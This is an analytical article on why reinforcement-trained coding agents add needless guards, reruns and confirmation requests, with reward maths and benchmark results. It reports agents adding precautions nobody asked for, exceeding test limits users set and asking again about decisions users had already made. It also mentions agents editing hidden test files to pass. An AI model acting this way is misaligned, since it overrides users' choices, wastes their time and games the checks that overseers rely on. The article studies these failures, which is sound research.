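# Asymmetric penalties and defensive overcaution in reinforcement-trained coding agents

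## What is defensive overcaution, and why are rewards blamed for it?

A coding agent is a language model that reads, edits and runs code in a repository (the files that make up a software project) over many steps with little supervision. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) defines an agent as something that runs tools in a loop to reach a goal. In this loop, a coding agent opens a file, changes it, runs the project's tests, reads the error messages, changes the file again, and eventually reports that the work is done.

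Defensive overcaution means taking more precautions against failure than the task and the available evidence call for. Programmers often complain about it in coding agents. An agent may wrap a simple calculation in checks for things that cannot happen, rewrite a whole function to fix one line, rerun a test that has already passed, or ask for permission that the user has already given. A common explanation is that developers train these agents largely by rewarding code that passes tests, so a crash lowers the reward while an unnecessary check usually does not.

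### A division with too many checks

Much of the complaint concerns exceptions. When a program cannot carry out an instruction, such as a division by zero, it raises an exception, which interrupts its normal flow. Unless other code catches the exception, the program stops and prints where the error occurred. Programmers often welcome such a crash during development because it helps them find the bug.

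Suppose, to invent a case, that an online shop needs the average price of the items in an order, and that an earlier step of the program refuses any order without items. One line of Python does the job:

```python
def average_price(total, count):
    return total / count
```

An overcautious agent might write this instead:

```python
def average_price(total, count):
    if total is None or count is None:
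        return 0.0
    if not isinstance(count, int):
        try:
            count = int(count)
        except ValueError:
            return 0.0
    if count == 0:
        return 0.0
    try:
        return total / count
    except Exception:
        return 0.0
```

The line `if count == 0` is a guard, code that checks for a bad condition before going on. The `return 0.0` beneath it is a fallback, which supplies a substitute value or path when something fails. Both versions give the same answer for every order that can reach them, so both pass any test built on such an order. If somebody breaks the earlier step and an empty order gets through, the short function stops with an error. The long one returns an average price of zero and the program continues, so the extra caution hides the fault.

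### The forms of overcaution

Whether a precaution is excessive depends on the facts of the case. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of repository tasks, calls an action an unnecessary risk treatment if it guards against a risk more than the available evidence warrants and lies outside the smallest set of actions that completes the task. Borrowing from risk management, the paper lists the kinds of evidence that can settle whether a precaution is excessive. The repository may show that the failure cannot occur, for instance because the type system excludes the bad input. Responsibility for the risk may lie elsewhere, as when an automatic service already runs the full test suite on every change. The instruction may specify how much checking to do, or the user may have decided to accept the risk.

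Under this definition, running a targeted test of the changed code or reviewing the changes one last time counts as ordinary development. A backup can be prudent in one task and needless in another. In the shop example, the guard against a count of zero is needless only because an earlier step refuses empty orders. The team based the scheme on actual use, screening 18,922 sessions in which developers used coding agents for routine work, keeping 5,574 stretches where an agent had gone beyond the evidence, and sorting them into 44 recurring situations.

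Guards and fallbacks are part of the code itself. In *Good Software Doesn't Double Check*, the pseudonymous programmer Boris the Brave (2026) gives a typical example in which the code, before using a height setting, checks that the settings contain a configuration, that the configuration contains a height, and that the height is a whole number. These checks are unnecessary if the programmer has already ensured all this at the point where the program loads its settings.

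Over-editing means changing more code than a correct fix needs. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) gives the example of a function with a one-line, off-by-one error in a loop or index. Changing that line is enough to pass all five of the task's tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed the same tests, but it deleted five lines and inserted 60, including input validation, data type conversions and a routine for masking missing values. Most of those 60 lines are guards, so the two forms occur together here, but a model can also over-edit by reorganising a calculation for no protective purpose.

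Needless checking consists of tests, reruns, backups or requests for confirmation that the task does not require and that do not change the code. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the plainest case in *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks*. The agent has run the one test the user asked for, and it has passed. The agent can now hand in the work, rerun the test on unchanged code, or run the project's entire test suite. All three options lead to the same result but take different amounts of time.

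Of the forms of needless checking, asking for confirmation already given affects the user most directly. A user tells the agent to delete a file, and the agent asks whether the user is sure, or quietly makes a copy before deleting it. *ParanoiaEval* counts both as excessive when the instruction shows that the user has already decided, because they reopen a choice that belonged to the user.

### How agents learn from test results

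Reinforcement learning trains a model on the consequences of its own attempts. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in a year-end review that training against automatically verifiable rewards became the de facto new major stage of language-model training in 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). Code suits the method well because a computer can run it and check the result.

The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) divides a training task into a description of the task, an environment in which the code runs, and a verifier made of two sets of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and should pass after the repair. Pass-to-pass tests already pass and should still pass afterward. A sprawling edit therefore loses reward only if it breaks something that a test covers.

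The model then attempts the task several times, and each complete attempt is called a rollout. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by a team led from the Chinese company Xiaomi, uses 16 rollouts per task in training. The verifier runs the tests on each finished repair and returns a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. This is an outcome reward, which means it depends only on the final result and not on the steps the agent took to reach it.

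Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, turns these rewards into a training signal by comparing the rollouts with one another. In the version that Dong and colleagues use, the advantage of rollout *i* is its reward minus the mean reward of its group:

*A*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ − *R̄*

If 4 of the 16 rollouts pass, the mean is 0.25, so each passing rollout has an advantage of +0.75 and each failing one −0.25. Training then makes the text from the passing rollouts more likely and the text from the failing ones less likely. When all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the comparison provides no training signal, so Dong and colleagues keep only groups with both outcomes.

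Two features of this procedure matter for overcaution. First, all passing rollouts in a group get the same credit, so a one-line repair and a sixty-line repair both score +0.75 in the example. Second, the credit applies to everything the agent did along the way. Karpathy criticized this on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in October 2025, comparing it to sucking supervision through a straw. If three attempts out of a hundred reach the right answer, he said, training strengthens every step in those three, including the wrong turns.

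Not every developer trains this way. *CodeMidas* (2026), a system that builds training tasks out of existing code, relies on test results alone, but it surveys earlier work that does not. One example is SWE-RL, which rewards a repair for resembling a reference repair and so penalizes superfluous changes to some extent. Other developers subtract reward for length. The argument about overcaution concerns the pure pass-or-fail scheme, which is common in published work.

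### The hypothesis and its first statements

The hypothesis is that training favours precaution past the point where it is useful because the reward penalises visible failures, such as crashes and failed tests, but not the hidden drawbacks of caution, such as longer running time, more review work, added complexity and masked errors. If adding a check doesn't lower the reward, even a tiny chance that it prevents a failure is enough for training to favour it.

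An early statement of the idea dates from about spring 2025, in *faul_sname's Shortform*, a running thread that a pseudonymous user started on the forum LessWrong in 2023. faul_sname compared how two generations of models might write a function that searches a network outward from several starting points. The original GPT-4 would write something short and clear that probably did not work. A model from early 2025, such as Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 or OpenAI's o3, would write something long that almost certainly did work, but was full of repeated input checks and code for recovering from impossible conditions. faul_sname's explanation was that the older model had learned to imitate existing code and please human raters, while the newer ones had to produce code that ran. Training therefore penalized tidy but buggy code strongly, and redundant checks lightly if at all. Both code listings were sketches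 of a style, and the post did not count how often either model wrote that way. In a reply, Bronson Schoen guessed at a related cause: models never have to maintain their code during training, so the problems a messy program causes later do not affect their reward.

The complaint became widely known that autumn. On 9 October, Karpathy (2025) wrote on X that he did not know what AI companies were doing to their models during reinforcement learning, but that the models were "mortally terrified of exceptions", however improbable. He added that exceptions are a normal part of healthy development and invited readers to sign a mock petition for better rewards when exceptions occur. A second post showed an absurdly long division function. In the Hacker News discussion, which the site frontpage reproduces, Karpathy explained that the code was "just a joke illustrating the point", and ChatGPT had introduced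 it as satire, so it is not a sample of what agents write on their own.

Karpathy's experience with his own project is better evidence, though it is still one person's. He had just written nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines that covers every step of building a small chatbot. He told Patel that the agents he tried were "way too over-defensive" and kept adding statements to catch exceptions, as if for commercial software, even though his code relied on assumptions he knew were safe.

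Boris the Brave's *Good Software Doesn't Double Check* (April 2026) states the hypothesis most directly. It attributes the habit to agents being rewarded when their code works and not penalized for length or poor quality, though it prefaces this explanation with "I think". That same month, the software engineer Bryan Cantrill, quoted in Willison (2026), made a related point without mentioning rewards. He argued that work takes a language model no effort, so the model has no reason to save anyone's future time, and systems grow larger instead of better.

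Two months later, Armin Ronacher, the programmer who created the web framework Flask, described the same behaviour from long use of agents in *The Coming Loop* (Ronacher, 2026). He finds agent-written code too defensive and too complex. He writes that agents respond to a local failure by adding a local defence, where a good engineer would make the bad state impossible. He worries most about set-ups in which a second program keeps sending the agent back to work, because each round can add another small defence until nobody understands the code as a whole. He cites Karpathy's remark but offers no theory of his own about training.

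These are practitioners' observations and conjectures. None of these writers checked them by comparing a model trained on test results with an otherwise identical model trained differently, and Karpathy said he did not know what the companies do. The Hacker News commenters also offered other explanations. Some blamed tutorials, beginners' programs and interview exercises in the training data, where handling every edge case earns approval. Others suspected human raters who mistake thorough-looking code for good code, or users whose instructions ask for extreme care. One reported constant trouble with Claude models and none with GPT-5, which would be surprising if test-based rewards were the only cause, unless the two companies' rewards differ.

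Most proponents of this argument also leave out a step. If tidy and bloated successes earn equal credit, precautions will spread only if rollouts that contain them pass more often than rollouts that don't. A Hacker News commenter called comex suggested how this could happen, while calling the idea pure speculation. Sometimes a model writes a program with a bug that raises an exception, but the program would still give the right answer if something caught the exception and continued. Catching it turns a failure into a pass. In a program that was already correct, the catch never runs and doesn't lower the score. Over many tasks, catching exceptions would occasionally gain reward and almost never lose any.

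That explanation fits guards and fallbacks, which change how the program behaves under test, much better than it fits needless checking. Luo and colleagues traced where successful runs of a small model first went beyond what the task required. The excess almost always began with a choice that left the repository unchanged, such as rerunning a test that had passed. Runs with such excess passed about as often as runs without it, so the outcome reward could not separate the two or favour the more cautious runs. A reward that ignores the hidden downsides of such reruns can explain why training fails to remove the habit, but the habit itself must have come from somewhere else.

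## When does a lopsided penalty make extra caution pay?

A precaution is worth taking when it saves more than it costs. Suppose a failure has probability *p* and would cost *L*, and a precaution costing *c* would prevent it for certain. Going without the precaution costs *pL* on average and taking it costs *c*, so the precaution pays when

*pL* > *c*, that is, when *p* > *c*/*L*.

The precaution breaks even when the probability of failure equals *c*/*L*. This threshold falls as the loss from a failure (*L*) grows and rises as the loss from taking the precaution (*c*) grows.

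### The same guard under two sets of costs

In the online shop example, with invented figures, a guard costs the team $20 in time spent reviewing it now and reading around it later, and a crash on the order page costs $2,000. The threshold is therefore 20/2,000, or 1%. If the team sees a 3% chance that the payment service will someday send a malformed reply and crash the page, a guard against it saves $60 on average and is worth its $20. If the chance that an empty order slips past the earlier check is 1 in 10,000, a guard against that saves only 20 cents on average. The team should leave that guard out, even though there is a small chance it will regret it.

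Now suppose an agent in training faces the second choice. *SWE-Master* (2026), a project that trains agents to repair software, uses the usual reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so *L* is 1, the reward lost by failing. The reward doesn't include the $20 of other people's time, so *c* and the threshold are both zero, and any positive *p* is enough to justify the guard. For example, if the tests have a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying an empty order and accept any answer except a crash, the guard raises the expected reward by 0.0001.

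That describes which behavior the reward favors, but training may be slow to produce it. A difference of 0.0001 would almost never show up among 16 rollouts of one task. The incentive is stronger for a general habit, such as catching every exception, because its small gains add up over many tasks.

Real precautions often work only part of the time. If a guard prevents a share *e* of the failures it is meant for, it saves *epL*, and the threshold rises to *c*/(*eL*). At a risk of 3%, a guard that catches half of the malformed payment replies is worth adding because its threshold is 2%, but one that catches a quarter is not, because its threshold is 4%. For the agent with *c* = 0, the threshold stays at zero however small *e* is, so even a nearly useless guard is worth adding.

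A precaution can also cause failures. If it breaks something with probability *s*, it is worth taking when (*ep* − *s*)*L* > *c*, which for the agent reduces to *ep* > *s*. This limits how much caution a pass-or-fail reward encourages. *SWE-Master* reports that early in training the model sometimes kept writing and changing tests until it ran out of room, without ever submitting its work. About 24% of these attempts already contained a correct repair. Under a rule that rewards only submitted work, they would get no reward because of the extra checking. Luo and colleagues similarly found that in the few overcautious runs that failed, repeatedly running the full test suite had led their small model to rewrite the test configuration or hit the time or step limit.

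The choice of whether to rerun a test that has already passed falls between these cases. With *ep*, *s* and *c* all at zero, the two options tie. Luo and colleagues call this choice a silent fork and prove that it adds exactly zero to the training update.

### Hidden tests and free insurance

An agent usually cannot see the tests that will decide its reward. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a training system for coding agents, withholds them until grading because agents had been editing the test files, at rates between 2.4% and 19.4%. Without seeing the tests, the agent can't tell which guards matter, so each one is protection against an input that the tests may or may not contain. A doctor who doesn't know what a court will accept as adequate care is in a similar position.

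In insurance terms, *c* is the premium and *L* is the insured loss. A risk-averse buyer will pay more than the expected loss to avoid uncertainty. A risk-neutral buyer, who cares only about the average result, buys a policy only if the premium is below the expected loss. If the premium is zero, both buy every policy.

So Karpathy's picture of models terrified of exceptions describes the code well, but neither terror nor risk aversion is needed to explain it. With only two possible rewards, an agent that passes with probability *P* has expected utility *u*(0) + *P*[*u*(1) − *u*(0)], where *u* is the value it places on each reward. As long as it values a pass above a failure, this is highest when *P* is highest, so a risk-averse agent and a risk-seeking one would choose the same guards.

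### Why punishing failure harder can do nothing

When the reward is pass-or-fail and taking precautions doesn't reduce it, developers can't adjust an agent's caution by changing the size of the penalty, because the threshold *c*/*L* is zero whether *L* is 1 or 1,000.

In standard GRPO the size of the penalty doesn't even reach the training update. The version that Dong and colleagues use subtracts the group's mean reward. The original method, as Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, set it out, then divides by the group's standard deviation σ, a measure of how far the rewards spread around their mean:

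*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − *R̄*)/σ

In the earlier group of 16 rollouts, 4 pass. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and σ is 0.433, so passing rollouts have an advantage of +1.73 and failing ones −0.58. If a failure scores −10 instead, the mean drops to −7.25, with passing rollouts 8.25 above it and failing ones 2.75 below. The gap between the two rewards is 11 times as wide, so σ is also 11 times as large, at 4.76. Dividing by σ gives the same advantages as before, +1.73 and −0.58.

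*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) gives a one-line general proof that the choice of reward values for pass and fail makes no difference in GRPO, provided a pass scores higher. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes any constant added to every reward. It then divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels any positive number that multiplies every reward. Switching from one pair of values to another amounts to one such multiplication and one such addition.

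Some developers leave out the division, so the harsher penalty makes all advantages in the example 11 times as large, which works like a bigger training step in the same direction. If the developers use a second penalty to keep the model near its starting point, the larger advantages can also let it move further away, since only the ratio between the reward and that penalty matters, as Matrenok and colleagues show. Neither effect changes whether the reward favors code with a guard over the same code without one. The pass-or-fail reward is lopsided because it doesn't penalize caution, and a larger penalty for failure doesn't change that.

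### A third outcome

Penalty size starts to matter when a model can abstain as well as succeed or fail. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most tests of language models reward guessing, because a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. It lists SWE-bench, a standard test of software repair, among these tests. It proposes telling the model that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a confidence level.

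If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −λ and abstaining scores 0, a model that is right with probability *q* expects *q* − (1 − *q*)λ from answering. Answering is therefore better than abstaining when *q* > λ/(1 + λ), so a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) sets the confidence threshold at *t*. The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3) and 90% for a penalty of 9. With no penalty, the threshold is zero and the model should always guess.

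The threshold rule also applies when the precaution is abstaining. Abstaining gives up the 1 point a right answer would earn, so *c* = 1. It avoids a fall from 1 to −λ, so *L* = 1 + λ. Abstaining therefore raises the expected reward when the chance of being wrong exceeds 1/(1 + λ). With λ at zero, that threshold is 100%, while the threshold for a guard that loses no reward is 0%. The same pass-or-fail reward can thus push an agent to guard against everything and never admit that it is stuck, so it doesn't teach general timidity.

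The third outcome also stops the penalty from cancelling. Suppose that of 16 rollouts 4 are right, 4 abstain and 8 are wrong. GRPO with the division gives these advantages:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 1 | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| 9 | +1.10 | +0.89 | −1.00 |

As the penalty grows, training treats abstaining less like a wrong answer and more like a right one. Some code-training rewards instead get a third value by scoring a crash below a wrong answer.

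However, the size of the penalty, λ, matters only when a group contains correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. *EchoSpec* (2026), which presents a method for training search agents, proves that λ cancels in a group with only abstentions and wrong answers, because the rewards again take just two values. As a result, a model trained with standard GRPO was abstaining on 61–79% of the answerable questions within 50 training steps, even though a penalty of 0.1 should lead it to answer whenever it is more than about 9% confident.

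Other experiments show that models respond to the size of the penalty but often miss the threshold. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), models trained on logic puzzles without a penalty answered almost everything and got about 15% wrong. Penalties of 1 to 5 brought wrong answers below 2%, and the models abstained on 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones, which roughly matches the rule. At a penalty of 20, the models abstained on everything.

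*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) tested the threshold more directly on school mathematics problems. The untrained model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, so the break-even penalty for a problem of average difficulty was 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. Below that penalty, the model kept answering, even on most of the problems where it should have abstained under the rule. At four times that penalty, it abstained even on problems it had always solved. It behaved as if it applied one policy to every problem instead of judging the risk of each.

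Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, explain how such a collapse can happen. They trained a small network in a maze, with a reward of 1 for crossing it, 0.4 for going to an easily reached safe square, and 0 for hitting a wall or running out of time. Within a few updates, GRPO produced a policy that went to the safe square every time. Once one outcome is nearly certain, the others hardly appear among the rollouts, and the training signal that could bring them back fades. *Abstention as an Action* (2026), which derives similar collapses mathematically, calls them "the dynamical caveat" to the proposal by Kalai and colleagues. The threshold rule identifies the behaviour that earns the most reward, but training can get stuck before reaching it.

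### Putting a price on caution

The other way to make penalty size matter is to deduct points for the precaution. If each unneeded test run lowers the score by 0.01, an attempt can score 1, 0.99 or 0, and the threshold for a run becomes 1%. A harsher penalty for failure then encourages more caution. If a failure scores −9, *L* is 10 and the threshold falls to 0.1%.

A developer can charge for time, tool calls or changed lines. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a commercial coding agent, subtracts a penalty for effort *x*, a weighted sum of the text the agent produces and reads, its tool calls and its turns:

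*C*(*x*) = [(1 + *kx*)^(1−*q*) − 1] / [*k*(1 − *q*)]

Here *k* and *q* are constants that set the shape of the curve. One more unit of effort adds a penalty of (1 + *kx*)^(−*q*), which shrinks as *x*, the effort already spent, grows. An unnecessary test run therefore adds a larger penalty on a task that takes three steps than on one that takes three hundred. This makes the threshold for checking higher on short tasks, where Cursor reasons that users notice a delay most.

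GRPO's division by the standard deviation can distort such deductions. Suppose that all 16 rollouts pass and one of them loses 0.01 for a needless rerun. The standard deviation is then only about 0.0024, and dividing by it turns the deduction into an advantage of −3.87, whereas outright failure in the earlier group brought only −0.58. A deduction of 0.5 or 0.0001 would give the same result, since this group too has only two reward values. Cursor leaves out the division because it gives small differences in behaviour far too much weight when every rollout is equally correct. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes the same problem in groups where every rollout fails and the division magnifies a minor bonus into a full-sized advantage. In groups with both passes and failures, the deduction stays in proportion to the penalty for failing, and the threshold works as the developer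 intended.

### Measured and unmeasured work

Economists studied rewards that cover only part of a job long before anyone trained coding agents. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and writing. Paying factory workers per piece can similarly raise output but lower quality, or lead workers to mistreat shared machines.

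In the model, a worker divides effort between a task that the employer can measure and one that it can't. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus rate for the measured result. Suppose the measurement is perfect. The best bonus rate is then

*B*₁ − *B*₂ · (*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂),

where *B*₁ and *B*₂ are what a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task is worth to the employer. The fraction, built from the worker's costs of effort, says how much unmeasured effort each extra unit of measured effort crowds out. If measured effort is worth 10, unmeasured effort 8, and each unit of the first displaces half a unit of the second, the best rate is 10 − 4 = 6. If the unmeasured effort is worth 20, the best rate is zero, although the employer values the measured task and can measure it flawlessly.

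In a starker version, a builder is renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not how much care the builder takes, and without care the job is worth nothing. Any bonus for punctuality draws all effort away from care. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best, even for a builder who is indifferent to risk. They note that risk aversion is "not essential" to their analysis, and it isn't essential to the case of the free guard either.

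For a coding agent, passing the tests is the measured task, and keeping the code short, clear and quick to review is the unmeasured one. The match is imperfect because the model assumes a worker dividing limited attention, and an agent that adds forty lines of guards isn't obviously taking attention from anything. The mistreated machine is a closer parallel, because the agent raises its measured output by using up the code's readability, which others depend on.

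The economists' main remedy, a fixed wage, does not carry over either. It works in their model because people will do some work without a bonus and will divide it as the employer asks. A constant reward gives GRPO no differences to learn from, so the agent would keep its existing habits. Better measurement of the neglected task does carry over. So do restrictions on what the worker may do, which Holmstrom and Milgrom treat as a substitute for incentives when performance is hard to assess. For a coding agent, such a restriction might be a rule about which files it may change.

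### Reading the exchange rate off a reward

Any reward that scores both failures and precautions implies an exchange rate between them, whether or not its designers chose one. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, devised a way to work it out without training anything. They compare three journeys: a car that reaches its destination, a car that stays parked, and a car that crashes halfway. Writing *G* for the total reward of a journey, they look for the risk at which driving and staying parked score equally well on average. With *p* as the probability of a crash, that happens when

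*p* = [*G*(arrive) − *G*(parked)] / [*G*(arrive) − *G*(crash)].

The break-even risk is again *c*/*L*, where *c* is the score given up by staying parked and *L* is the score lost by crashing instead of arriving. If arriving scores 100, staying parked 0 and crashing −900, the break-even risk is 100/1,000, or 10%. On a 10-kilometre trip, driving is then worthwhile for a car that crashes about once every 95 kilometres.

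Knox and colleagues applied the test to nine published rewards for self-driving cars that gave enough detail. Under seven of them, a car certain to crash would still score higher by setting out than by staying parked. The other two scored the crash below staying parked, but still favored driving when the risk of a crash was far too high. Even under the strictest of the nine, driving would score higher than staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the team's rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply.

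These rewards are lopsided in the opposite direction from those of coding agents, because they penalize failure too lightly relative to caution. The designers may have kept the crash penalty small because a large one could teach a car that still drives badly never to move, much as the maze network learned to head for the safe square. Knox and colleagues answer that developers can avoid this by starting with a more capable driver, or by starting with a small crash penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves.

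The same test applies to a coding reward, where the three attempts are a repair that passes without the precaution, one that passes with it, and one that fails. Under *SWE-Master*'s reward they score 1, 1 and 0, so the break-even risk is (1 − 1)/(1 − 0), which is zero. Knox and colleagues separately warn that in such cases, when a reward leaves out something people care about, every amount of it counts as equally good. To give an agent the shop team's threshold of 1%, a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing would have to subtract 0.01 for the precaution.

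## How much needless checking do coding agents do?

Counting needless checks requires deciding what each task needed. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo et al., October 2026) does this by giving agents two versions of every task, with the same request and tests for success but a single differing fact. The fact makes a particular precaution unnecessary in one version and is removed or reversed in the other, where the same precaution may be reasonable. An agent that takes the precaution less often when the fact is present is responding to it.

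The benchmark has 200 such pairs from 50 open-source repositories, 34 written in Python and 16 in Go. In 89 pairs the fact is somewhere in the repository, and in 111 it is one sentence of the user's instruction. The fact is always worded as a statement about the world, such as "this is the final version", and never as an order such as "do not add checks", so the agent has to work out for itself what the fact implies.

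### Four reasons a precaution can be needless

The pairs fall into four equal groups, one for each kind of evidence that can make a precaution excessive. The groups are named after the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's categories of risk response.

In *avoidance* tasks, the failure that a check would guard against can't happen. In one task, the agent has to replace an expression with a method available only in Python 3.10 and later. The project doesn't support older versions, so a fallback for them is unnecessary. In the paired version, according to a note in the repository, another tool copies this code and still runs on Python 3.8, so the fallback is needed.

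In *transfer*, another person or system is responsible for the risk. The agent has to fix one line in a program that loads settings. An automatic service already tests every proposed change on three operating systems and six versions of Python, so the agent has no reason to run the full test suite. The paired version of the task removes the service's configuration.

*Mitigation* means reducing a risk to a stated level and no further. For example, a user asks whether the tests pass and says that running one named test file is enough. An agent that runs other files, or runs the same file twice, exceeds that limit. The paired version omits the limit.

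With *acceptance*, the user has decided to live with the risk. For example, an agent has to change a version number to 0.16.1 in two files, and the user mentions that this is the final release identity. Asking whether the number is final would be fair if the user hadn't said so, but here the user has already settled the question.

### Who decides what was needless

Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judges the runs using the record of commands, edits and messages, a card listing the task's requirements, and four examples labelled by people. For each extra action, it assesses whether the action would be reasonable if the decisive fact were absent. Ordinary development steps and rerunning a test after fixing a failure don't count against an agent.

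The judge agreed with human experts on 96.5% of the 200 runs that both had labelled. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.93. Because the judge is also one of the eight models under test, Luo and colleagues had a competitor's model, Claude Sonnet 5, judge 3,200 of the runs again. The two judges' rates differed by no more than 2.5 percentage points for any agent.

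### What the eight models did

Four Claude models ran in Claude Code and four GPT models ran in Codex, three times on each version of each task, for 9,600 runs in all. When the decisive fact was present, the share of runs with a needless precaution ranged from 11.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 58.7% for Claude Opus 5. The GPT models fell between 18.2% and 25.5%.

Across all eight models, agents took the precaution in 48.4% of runs without the fact and 24.2% with it. The first figure is not a rate of excess, since nothing in those versions made the precaution needless. The drop shows that agents do respond to evidence, but they still took the precaution half as often as before when the evidence had removed the reason for it. The response varied greatly with the kind of fact:

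| Why the precaution is needless | Taken without the fact | Taken with the fact |
|---|---|---|
| The failure can't happen (avoidance) | 39.2% | 30.2% |
| Somebody else handles it (transfer) | 21.8% | 20.9% |
| The user stated how much is enough (mitigation) | 78.5% | 26.4% |
| The user accepted the risk (acceptance) | 54.0% | 19.3% |

Agents behaved almost exactly the same when another party already owned the check as when nobody did, and the difference of 0.9 points is well within chance. Luo and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation than distrust of other parties' checks, which is that agents may not have seen that someone else owned the check. The facts about mitigation and acceptance are in the user's instruction, which the agent always reads, while most of the others are in repository files that it may never open. Separating the two explanations would require putting the same fact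 in both places.

The large drop under mitigation also calls for caution, because the agents may have been following an instruction more than weighing a risk. A user who writes that one test run "is all that is needed" has more or less told the agent to stop, even though the sentence is phrased as a statement. Luo and colleagues saw a similar dependence on stated limits in their study of silent forks, where four leading models overchecked in 2.6–21.4% of runs when the instruction set a limit and 64.0–97.9% when it didn't.

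In one pair of runs, GPT-5.6 Terra was slower and gave the user a worse answer without the sentence naming the test file. With the sentence, it ran one command and reported after 10 seconds that 69 tests had passed. Without it, the model ran the project's whole test collection, which included optional components for Microsoft's Azure cloud. The package those components need was not installed, so after 45 seconds the model reported 86 errors unrelated to the state of the code.

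A low rate of needless precautions doesn't always reflect good judgement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate partly because it seldom took these precautions even when the fact that made them needless was absent (30.0% of runs). Claude Haiku 4.5's rate dropped from 51.3% without that fact to 17.7% with it, so it was much better at telling the two situations apart.

Models that completed more tasks did not take fewer needless precautions either. Completion rates ranged from 88.3% to 97.6%, and their correlation with the rate of needless precautions was 0.55. If anything, the more successful models took more needless precautions, but with eight models the result is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.17), and a real link in either direction could easily go unnoticed.

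Of the runs with a needless precaution, 92.7% still passed their tests, compared with about 94% of all runs in which the fact was present. A pass-or-fail reward would therefore have given full credit to nearly all the runs with a needless precaution.

These percentages don't describe everyday work, because Luo and colleagues built the tasks around situations in which they had already seen agents go too far. The logs they drew those situations from give a rough idea of the ordinary rate. At most 29% of the sessions contained a confirmed case of an agent going too far, although the automatic screening may have missed others.

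### What developers thought of it

The team showed 800 successful runs to 20 developers, each with at least five years of professional experience, to find out whether needless precautions bothered them. Half of the runs contained one. Two developers rated each run without knowing which model had produced it or what the judge had decided.

On a five-point scale, average satisfaction was 2.58 for runs with a needless precaution and 3.85 for runs without. Developers would have accepted the output as it stood in 38% of the runs with a needless precaution and 78% of the others. Satisfaction averaged 3.05 when the excess was minor, such as one quick extra test run, and 2.20 when it was clear, such as a new file or a much wider round of testing. Acceptance was lowest, at 28%, for runs in which the agent went past a limit the user had set.

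The study may overstate how much this matters in practice. The developers saw the decisive fact alongside a record of the agent's actions, and the rating scale defined low scores by wasted time, maintenance burden and corrections. A user who never looks at the log may notice a second test run only as a slightly longer wait. A needless guard, however, stays in the code for somebody to read later.

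### Work after the first correct fix

In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) measured excess work by counting the steps an agent took after its code was first correct. They call this count the termination lag. To find it, they saved the code after every step and, once the run was over, ran the benchmark's official tests on each distinct version. The agent never saw the results.

The main comparison used two open models, Qwen3-Coder and Laguna-XS.2, on repair tasks in Python and in a mix of nine languages. In the median successful run, 35–60% of the steps came after the first correct fix. On the Python tasks, Qwen3-Coder typically had the right fix by step 30 and stopped at step 48, while Laguna-XS.2 had it by step 38 and stopped at step 95. The share was similar for newer commercial models, at 54% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 36% for GPT-6 Luna.

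After the fix, the agents spent 48–63% of their steps checking their work by running tests, writing new ones and building the project, and another 15–29% on further reading and searching.

Not all of that is needless, because the agent doesn't know that its code is correct. Qwen3-Coder produced a correct fix at some point on about 44% of the Python tasks, and in 82% of those runs its first edit was already correct. Its first edit was therefore right on roughly 36% of all the tasks, so submitting it unchecked would be reckless. In the other settings, the first edit was already correct in 38–80% of the runs that eventually produced a correct fix, so many repairs depended on further work. The termination lag is therefore best read as an upper limit on the wasted work.

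Continuing after a correct fix also risks breaking it. In 1–8% of the runs that reached a correct fix, the agent later broke it and handed in failing code. In another 3–31%, it broke the fix and then repaired it. Running a test doesn't normally change the code, so the damage comes from further edits, which made up only 2–6% of the later steps for most models. In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked at 16,758 runs and found this to be a common way for capable models to fail. In most of the failures they examined in two widely used agent systems, the agent had edited the right functions but still handed in a wrong repair. In the largest group of these, the agent reached correct code and then overwrote it or kept changing it back and forth.

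### When is another check worth its price?

Under the threshold rule, a check that will probably find nothing can still be worth making if a failure would be far worse than the effort of checking.

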